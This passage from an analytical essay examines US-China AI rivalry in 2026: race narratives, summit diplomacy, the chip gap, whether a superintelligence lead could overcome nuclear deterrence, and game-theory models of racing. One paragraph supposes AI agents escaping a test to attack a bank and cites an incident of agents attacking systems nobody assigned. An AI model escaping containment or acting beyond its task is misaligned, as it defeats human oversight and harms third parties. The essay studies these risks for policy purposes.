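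The commerce ministry made a stronger statement on 9 September, about distillation. The day before, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that distillation is a normal practice, that some American companies distil Chinese models too, and that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Some reports have presented the statement as a reply to Amodei, but it came three days before his essay.

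In the same statement, the ministry also objected to American AI companies that write broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements, according to a Chinese-language report for China News Service (Yin, 2026). The ministry named no company, but Anthropic's refusal to serve firms with majority Chinese ownership fits the description.

In these statements, Beijing describes AI as an industry from which the United States is trying to exclude it, which fits the aims of AI+. But a government that secretly wanted superintelligence would make the same complaints, because it would need the same chips and models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom Castillo and Chan interviewed, pointed to a practical difficulty that exists whatever Beijing's aim. If Washington wants China's help with the safety of frontier models while restricting the computing power China needs to build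 them, Chinese officials will ask what they are supposed to cooperate on.

The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI's security risks. But Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) describes an essay by a top security official who accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Trump said the calls for a slowdown were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Amodei's proposal thus looked in each capital like a trick to help the other country.

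### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, wrote the best-known criticism of the race narrative, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He argues that the idea that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage misrepresents what China is doing. He considers the idea dangerous because it could come true. If American leaders race because they believe China is racing, Chinese leaders will eventually have a reason to race too.

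Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article, which describes how American companies spread the idea. Fear of losing an AI race took hold in Washington in 2017, after China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

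Other companies also cited competition with China in policy debates. In 2018, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Scale AI, then run by Alexandr Wang, and the data company Palantir asked for more military spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

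Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 urged a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Two months later, he and Schmidt warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage.

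Transformer argues that officials in the Biden administration came to believe three things after ChatGPT's release in 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. People who believe all three have a strong reason to slow China down, almost regardless of the consequences. In The Cairo Review, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the resulting policy to two older ideas. AI safety researchers had proposed controlling computing power to keep dangerous AI away from any malicious user, while officials were looking for technologies that the United States could deny its rivals. Triolo writes that in about 2021 and 2022 the two ideas merged into a policy directed at China.

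Triolo also argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. But an army can still use a model that a civilian company has published for anyone to download. In 2025 he believed that Chinese officials knew about the American theory of a decisive advantage but probably hadn't worked out what it would mean for them. If he was right, American policymakers were responding to a Chinese strategy that did not yet exist, and were also showing Chinese officials why they might want one.

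Describing AI as a race may already have done some harm. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's talk of a race for global dominance made life much harder for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

The Trump administration has no single view of what it is racing for. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, said America would win if the world ran on American technology instead of China's. By that definition, the race is for customers, and selling chips to China could even help America win.

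The history of lobbying is good evidence that companies had reasons to exaggerate, but a claim that helps someone make money can still be true. Arms manufacturers, for example, profited from fear of Soviet missiles that did exist. Transformer is also in an awkward position, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the research organisations that, by Transformer's account, shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses this connection. Judging whether the story is false requires evidence about China.

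### The evidence that China is racing too

Some Chinese companies openly want superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, described a roadmap in which AGI is only the beginning. In its three stages, AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, then improves itself and surpasses them. The last stage resembles Good's intelligence explosion, and Wu presented it as a goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

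Transformer accepts that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want AGI, but says their companies have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Transformer adds that Chinese researchers disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao think true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world.

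Neither reply is decisive. A company can want superintelligence and be too poor to pursue it as fast as it would like. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. This explains their behaviour but doesn't show what they would do with more of both. If China's chip industry catches up, their strategy, which now emphasises cheap, widely used models, could become more like the American one. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a body may also want it just as much as one who expects it to come from a data centre.

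The Chinese state also spends heavily on chips and AI. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and in 2025 it created an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan. Supporters of the race view can point out that a superintelligence project would need computing power more than anything else. But China also needs chips for cars, phones, weapons and ordinary chatbots, and American export controls have given it a reason to make them at home whatever its leaders think about superintelligence.

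Beijing's published plans may also be a poor guide to what it will do. AI+ appeared a year before the rapid progress that alarmed Amodei, and a State Council document on industrial policy isn't where a government would announce a military programme. American policy changed within a few years once officials became convinced that AGI might be near. Chinese leaders can read the same essays and test the same models, and in September 2026 they heard the American president tell the United Nations how important it was to win.

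### How to recognise a race to superintelligence

Unlike a state pursuing AI in general, a state that wanted superintelligence first would keep its methods secret, because a rival that learned them could catch up. China's leading companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone, including an American competitor, can download and study them. This helps with AI+, which needs thousands of businesses to adapt AI to their own work. If Beijing told its best laboratories to stop publishing, that would be one of the clearest signs that its aims had changed, although a company might also stop on its own to earn more from its models.

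A state racing to superintelligence would probably also bring its best researchers into a central project, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. Dozens of companies competing for customers duplicate work and lose staff to each other, which wastes time if the government thinks one breakthrough will decide everything. The same competition helps a government that wants many uses of AI, because it keeps prices low and produces products for different industries.

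The concentration of chips is perhaps the most useful sign of a race to superintelligence, because others can observe some of it. Training the largest models and running thousands of AI researchers requires a lot of computing power under one authority. Serving hospitals and factories requires chips too, but companies can spread them across many data centres and owners. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, and describes such a move as necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI at scale.

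Chinese purchases of American chips also suggest that Beijing is not racing to superintelligence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China could buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence, but had placed few orders while it tried to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that believed the next two years would decide the century would probably buy every chip it could get. Beijing appears to value independence from American suppliers more than speed. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Bessent has an interest in presenting American chip policy as successful, and Chinese companies also smuggle chips and rent them abroad.

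All these signs can mislead. A well-run secret project would leave little public evidence. A state could also let companies do the early work, then take over their chips and staff when superintelligence seemed close, which would look like ordinary commercial competition until quite late. China's intelligence agencies have the same problem judging the United States, where a few companies hold most of the chips, keep their best models' weights secret and say they are trying to automate AI research.

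By these tests, neither government is clearly running a race to superintelligence. The American companies are racing towards it, and Washington wants them to stay ahead of China, even though its officials disagree about how close it is. Several Chinese companies have similar ambitions but far fewer chips, and their government's visible policies are mostly about using AI. So the critics are right that Washington has often described China's strategy as a copy of Silicon Valley's. But their evidence is about the present, and Beijing could change course quickly. The American case for a lead also doesn't depend entirely on Beijing's intentions, because a Chinese company could reach superintelligence without a state plan, and the party could then take control of it.

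### The diplomacy of 2026

While their officials accused each other of seeking dominance, the two governments also began to talk. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in almost nine years. A Fudan University commentary (2026) credits the visit with bringing AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two countries. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the American specialists were less confident and called the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain. By early September, China's commerce ministry was saying that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI.

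Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before Xi's return visit in September. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said the two leading countries in AI needed to be more open with each other. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described candid and constructive exchanges but, as Sedensky notes, gave no specifics about AI.

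Trump lowered expectations on the day he met Xi at the White House, writing that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). According to China's account of the meeting, Xi told Trump that their countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

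The two governments published the results separately on 25 and 26 September. Both announced a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they used different names for the technology. The wording in this table comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts, and from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

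| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Shared name for the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence", according to the White House | Uses "AI" throughout |

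The difference in names probably doesn't affect what the talks cover, since SI is only the Trump administration's name for AI. But it shows that each side gives little weight to the other's account. The White House announced that China had accepted Trump's preferred term, but the next day Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "AI" instead.

The channel itself could be useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and help Beijing stop the agents. This scenario is plausible because, in the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack.

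But neither government has said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also found no definition in the White House fact sheet. A government might hesitate to report an accident if the report would reveal what its most advanced AI could do, or which of the government's own systems the AI had broken into. A message saying that an attack was an accident would also help only if the other side believed it.

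The two governments also disagree about what the talks should lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Three days after the summit ended, Guo called for the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. Bessent was more ambitious than Kratsios about bilateral talks. According to Anadolu Agency, he suggested that the two countries might later discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, or to terrorists and other groups using AI to acquire cyber or biological weapons.

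ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the emphasis on contacts below the presidential level could make relations more durable. Such contacts may matter more for AI than for most subjects, since engineers and officials would have to understand an incident before the two presidents could respond sensibly.

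Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, around a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. In a speech on 10 November, described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

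In a television interview on 20 November, after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said competition between the two countries wouldn't affect it.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding, as Bessent describes it, would also cover a conventional attack, such as a missile strike on an air base or an invasion. If both governments kept to it, neither would have to fear that the other's AI might start a war by itself, which is part of the danger Rendall and colleagues describe.

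Its limits are unclear even in Bessent's account. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of major operations. A drone that chooses its own target during a battle might break the first version and comply with the second. He also did not explain how much a person would have to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI-generated list of targets is involved in the decision but can hardly check the targets. It would be very hard for outsiders to tell whether a country's weapons followed such a rule, because a drone that waits for a person's approval in peacetime could act without it in war after a software change.

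### What the two governments did not agree

None of these agreements slows AI development. Those announced in September would let each country train models of any size, automate as much of its AI research as it liked, and build superintelligence if it could. They don't require inspections or limit chips or data centres. The military understanding restricts one use of AI, and a government could honour it fully while racing to build a more capable system than its rival's.

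Sedensky reports that Trump resisted a slowdown because he thought it would help China catch up, and at the September summit he was reluctant to add safeguards that might make the United States lose its lead. In November Bessent still said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Xi has asked for AI to remain under human control and for cooperation against misuse, but neither request is an offer to hold back if the United States does. Katzke and Futerman's argument would require such an offer.

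Supporters of joint restraint can still take some encouragement from these events. If the contest is a trust game, small promises let each side test, at little risk, whether the other keeps its word. A year of honest reports about real incidents would give both governments better evidence of this than speeches could, and so would the discovery that one of them had hidden a serious accident. By early December, though, there was little public record by which to judge the channel. The September texts had promised a session of the dialogue for November, but AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview after Shenzhen mentions only the military understanding.

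Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's list of unfinished business for that meeting covers tariffs and the trade truce. Stan reports that the American hosts have already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any new limit on superintelligence would therefore have to come from the two presidents.

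## Whether the first to superintelligence would gain control over rivals

The agreements of 2026 leave both countries free to build superintelligence. Getting there first would give one country control over the other only if it had a lead, kept or widened that lead, and turned better AI into weapons or wealth, and if rivals failed to respond in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that even the first country to build AGI might never get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

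### How far ahead the United States is

American AI models are months ahead of China's. CAISI estimates the lead at 8 months and Amodei at 6 to 12, both consistent with Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which puts the gap at several months or more.

The lead in computing power is much larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This matches the 4 percent that Anthropic cites. The share would halve in 2027 because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

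Memory is Huawei's main problem in making AI chips. The chips need stacks of very fast memory to keep their processors supplied with data, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. If it then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

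The same gap appears in the largest data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power from the number and size of its cooling units, and from that how many chips it could run. Blurred fan blades showed which buildings were operating. The site is among China's largest, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power.

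China has less trouble with buildings and electricity than with chips. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that China could make enough good chips within a few years and then build power stations faster than the United States. His prediction about construction has held up better than the one about chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, though many of them do ordinary computing rather than AI.

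The table measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of those chips | 880,000 | 23 million | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of one leading site | 81,000 (Horinger; range 36,000 to 141,000) | About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | Cottier and Bye |
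| Data centres of all kinds | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | Everlyn and colleagues |

Chinese companies can use more computing power than China makes, because they also rent it abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented power at about 1 million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's whole output for the year. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

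Washington has loosened one control on chips and tightened another. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the "presumption of denial" for companies applying to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. Officials now judge each application separately, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Bessent says, however, that Chinese companies have ordered few.

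ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the November rule on renting chips requires foreign data centres with customers in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify who uses their chips. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements. The rule came during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If data-centre owners report their customers honestly, the rule could deprive Chinese companies of as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year, though customers that use a local company to conceal their identity will be harder to find.

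An advantage in chips produces only a short lead in models. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that with five times the compute, the United States would be only three to six months ahead. One reason is that AI companies increase their inputs quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calculates that effective training compute, which combines more chips with better methods, grows more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a company with equally good methods and a fifth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current level in about eight months, and one with a twenty-fifth would need about 17 months.

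### How rivals copy a lead

Followers can catch up faster by copying. Distillation lets a company train its model on the answers of a rival's model without doing all the research needed to produce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and a co-author that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. But a follower can distil only a model it can use. A company that kept its best AI for its own research would give up sales, but rivals could not catch up by distilling that AI.

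Spies could steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a company could not reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. The algorithms used to build the model are also worth stealing. Aschenbrenner thought the American lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If China stole an AI that could do AI research, it could start an intelligence explosion of its own.

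A company that publishes its model's weights gives away much of its lead. Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-34B seemed to reuse the design of Meta's openly published Llama 2, with only a few lines of code changed. Chinese companies have since published strong models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which American companies can study. Anthropic thinks Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private.

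Stealing an AI model does not give the thief more chips to run it on. With a twenty-fifth of the leader's chips, a thief could run about a twenty-fifth as many copies of a stolen AI researcher. The thief could therefore match the leader's AI in ability overnight but still be able to do far less research with it.

### Whether the lead would grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on how fast the world's research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year. The research effort that AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies make their models about ten times more efficient and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. This growth adds little to the total while AI does a tiny share of the world's research. But if people and AI each did half, another 25-fold increase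 in AI research effort would multiply the total by 13 in a year.

They expect shortages of electricity, chips and data to slow these trends within about a decade. They also see a roughly even chance of a software feedback loop, in which AI keeps finding better ways to build AI without needing more chips. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double the performance of AI software. Most inventions don't speed up their own improvement this way. The first successful office photocopier, released in 1959, must have saved its makers some time designing the next one, but the benefit soon ran out.

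More thinking speeds up some kinds of research more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Military research includes both kinds of work. An AI could look for flaws in a rival's software without running physical experiments, but researchers would have to test a new submarine detector at sea.

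The best evidence of a speed-up inside an AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

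Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more confident that AI will soon automate AI research than that an intelligence explosion will follow. Some economists had argued that extra researchers would achieve little without more chips for their experiments. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up refutes the strongest version of that view, but a shortage of chips could still hold research back later. Such a shortage would probably hurt China more than the United States, so it could both slow the explosion and widen the American lead.

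Delaney suggests that a country far enough ahead could also use its AI to interfere with its rivals' AI projects. Its lead would then last even if copying remained easy.

### What a six-month lead would be worth

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR publication, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On mostly software tasks, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a six-month lead is about 1.7 doublings, so the leader's model could do tasks about 3.2 times as long as the follower's. If the leader's time horizon were 27 hours, the follower's would be about eight and a half.

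A lead can also be measured by how much research it allows. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead allows as much research as five years at the old pace.

| Lead | Difference in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Research at the old pace, if AI makes it ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 5 years |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 10 years |
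| 24 months | 100-fold | 20 years |

Aschenbrenner sees a technological advantage of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War, and only a 24-month lead would reach that. A six-month lead would equal 25 years of progress only if AI made research 50 times faster. At the twofold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would equal one year.

Neither figure measures power over a rival. If two models can both break into the same electrical grid, it may not matter that one can work on its own three times as long. The side that is behind could also divide a long task into shorter ones and have people check the work in between. The test tasks also cover only some of what a government needs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

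Five years of research progress does not give a country five years' worth of finished weapons, and even finished weapons may not give it control over its rivals. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union but did not use them to conquer the world. In the podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the guests attribute this to ethical and political constraints. A government with a monopoly on superintelligence might feel less constrained, but it would have to decide much faster if its rival were only six months behind.

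### From better AI to weapons and wealth

Even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and trained soldiers. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that people would have to settle thousands of details and resolve disputes between organisations with different goals. He thinks the greatest military benefit may go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient.

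Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of this work. He thinks robot factories could make billions of drones and that the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful, because progress in robotics has been relatively slow and military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons. The leader's advantage in robots could also be short. If the first robot factories took two years to build, a rival six months behind could open its own six months after the leader.

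Cyberattacks need no factories, so they could turn a short lead into power more quickly. Fearon accepts that an AI could greatly strengthen a conventional attack if it disabled the enemy's communications while protecting its own side's, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An advantage like this might decide who governs Taiwan without giving China control over the United States.

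Wealth has a similar limit, even if it comes faster than Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have been almost helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon points out that American wealth and military strength also haven't forced North Korea to stop its nuclear programme.

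Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own. A leader in AI with much better drones, cyberattacks and missile defences could perhaps dominate those that no nuclear power would defend. To control China, Russia or the United States, it would need a way round their nuclear weapons.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner thinks missile defence could stop the missiles that survived a disarming strike, because robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each one. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. But if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1 percent that got through could have destroyed three cities.

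Fearon argues that the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time, which would require thousands of steps to go as planned. As an invented example, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 percent. Some failures would not harm the attack, and an AI might design an attack with fewer steps. But the attacker could not know the true odds without a rehearsal.

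A defender could make those odds worse. Fearon suggests using decoys, moving weapons randomly, and putting missile submarines in large lakes, where an enemy's submarine hunters couldn't reach them. A defender could also hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

Smuggled weapons would get past even a perfect missile defence. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. An AI might learn to detect such shipments, but plenty of drugs get through even though governments try hard to stop them.

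Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that an attack could destroy 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenal and still fail, because the remaining 5 percent could do unacceptable damage to the United States. They doubt that most leaders would take the risk without complete certainty. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez in an interview that nuclear weapons don't prevent every kind of pressure. The country ahead in AI might still get its way in trade or in a dispute over minor territory. But Fearon expects that a nuclear power would answer a threat to its vital interests with a threat of its own, even if it were losing the conventional war.

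The best reply to Fearon is that AI could advance too quickly for rivals to protect their weapons. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military equipment ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leader in AI might then quickly build what it needed to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, while countries with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States might have been tempted to strike first in the 1950s if it had obtained intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union still depended on bombers. Technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its weapons, but AI could shorten the time available. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast AI progress could open dangerous periods of vulnerability.

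Some countermeasures, such as scattering mobile launchers or putting bombers in the air, take only days, but building new submarines takes years. A country that waited until its rival had superintelligence might therefore have few options left, but it can start earlier. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences, and it began without any threat from superintelligence. Fearon admits that such precautions are expensive and create new dangers. A nuclear device hidden abroad, for example, could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands.

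### The weakest step

The weakest part of the case for lasting control is the claim that rivals could not respond in time, at least when those rivals have nuclear weapons. The United States already has a lead, and METR's evidence makes it plausible that AI will help widen it. Turning better AI into weapons may be slow, but a country with enough time could do it. But a disarming attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, and the enemy could move its weapons at the last moment. While the leader prepared, its rivals could also copy its AI or sabotage its data centres.

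A sudden enough intelligence explosion could change this judgement. It might give the leader decades of progress before anyone else could react, perhaps including weapons nobody has imagined. Fearon offers no defence against an AI that could brainwash the officers who control nuclear weapons, though he thinks such powers are unlikely. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a faster explosion would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case even the leading country would not win.

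## What the models of racing and restraint show

If people could lose control of superintelligence, a race to build it could end in disaster for both the winner and the loser. A government might still race because it expected its rival to. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this reasoning holds and how dangerous superintelligence would have to seem before holding back made sense. They have to estimate the actual danger by other means.

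### Two games

Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing AGI, and each can either work carefully or accelerate by spending less on safety. In this example, which uses invented numbers, getting AGI first is worth 10 and getting it second is worth nothing. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first, while a country that accelerates alone comes first 90 percent of the time. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' results by the same amount. Each cell gives A's average result, then B's.

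If the danger costs each country 2:

| | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| A accelerates | 7, −1 | 3, 3 |

If the danger costs each country 6:

| | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| A accelerates | 3, −5 | −1, −1 |

When the danger is set at 2, accelerating is A's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever B does. A gets 7 instead of 5 if B is careful, and 3 instead of −1 if B accelerates. B is in the same position, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 3, although both would get 5 if both were careful.

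When the danger carries a penalty of 6, A does best by copying B. It gets 5 instead of 3 by matching a careful rival, and −1 instead of −5 by matching a reckless one. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt. The situation is stable whether both countries are careful or both accelerate, because neither would gain by changing course alone. The result therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

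The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the general rule. Let V be how much more coming first is worth than coming second, x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, and c the harm from the danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × V is greater than c, and a trust game if it is smaller. In the tables, (0.5 − x) × V is 0.4 × 10, or 4.

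Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries face the full danger as soon as either accelerates. Once its rival has accelerated, a country can't make anyone safer by staying careful, so mutual acceleration remains stable however large the danger is.

Katzke and Futerman also think the superpowers face a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion after raising their score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, partly because cooperation might make war less likely. Such scores are judgements, and a sceptic could choose different ones that produce a prisoner's dilemma.

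### How much safety racers give up

Real developers can cut safety by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice in a race between n teams to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

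A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

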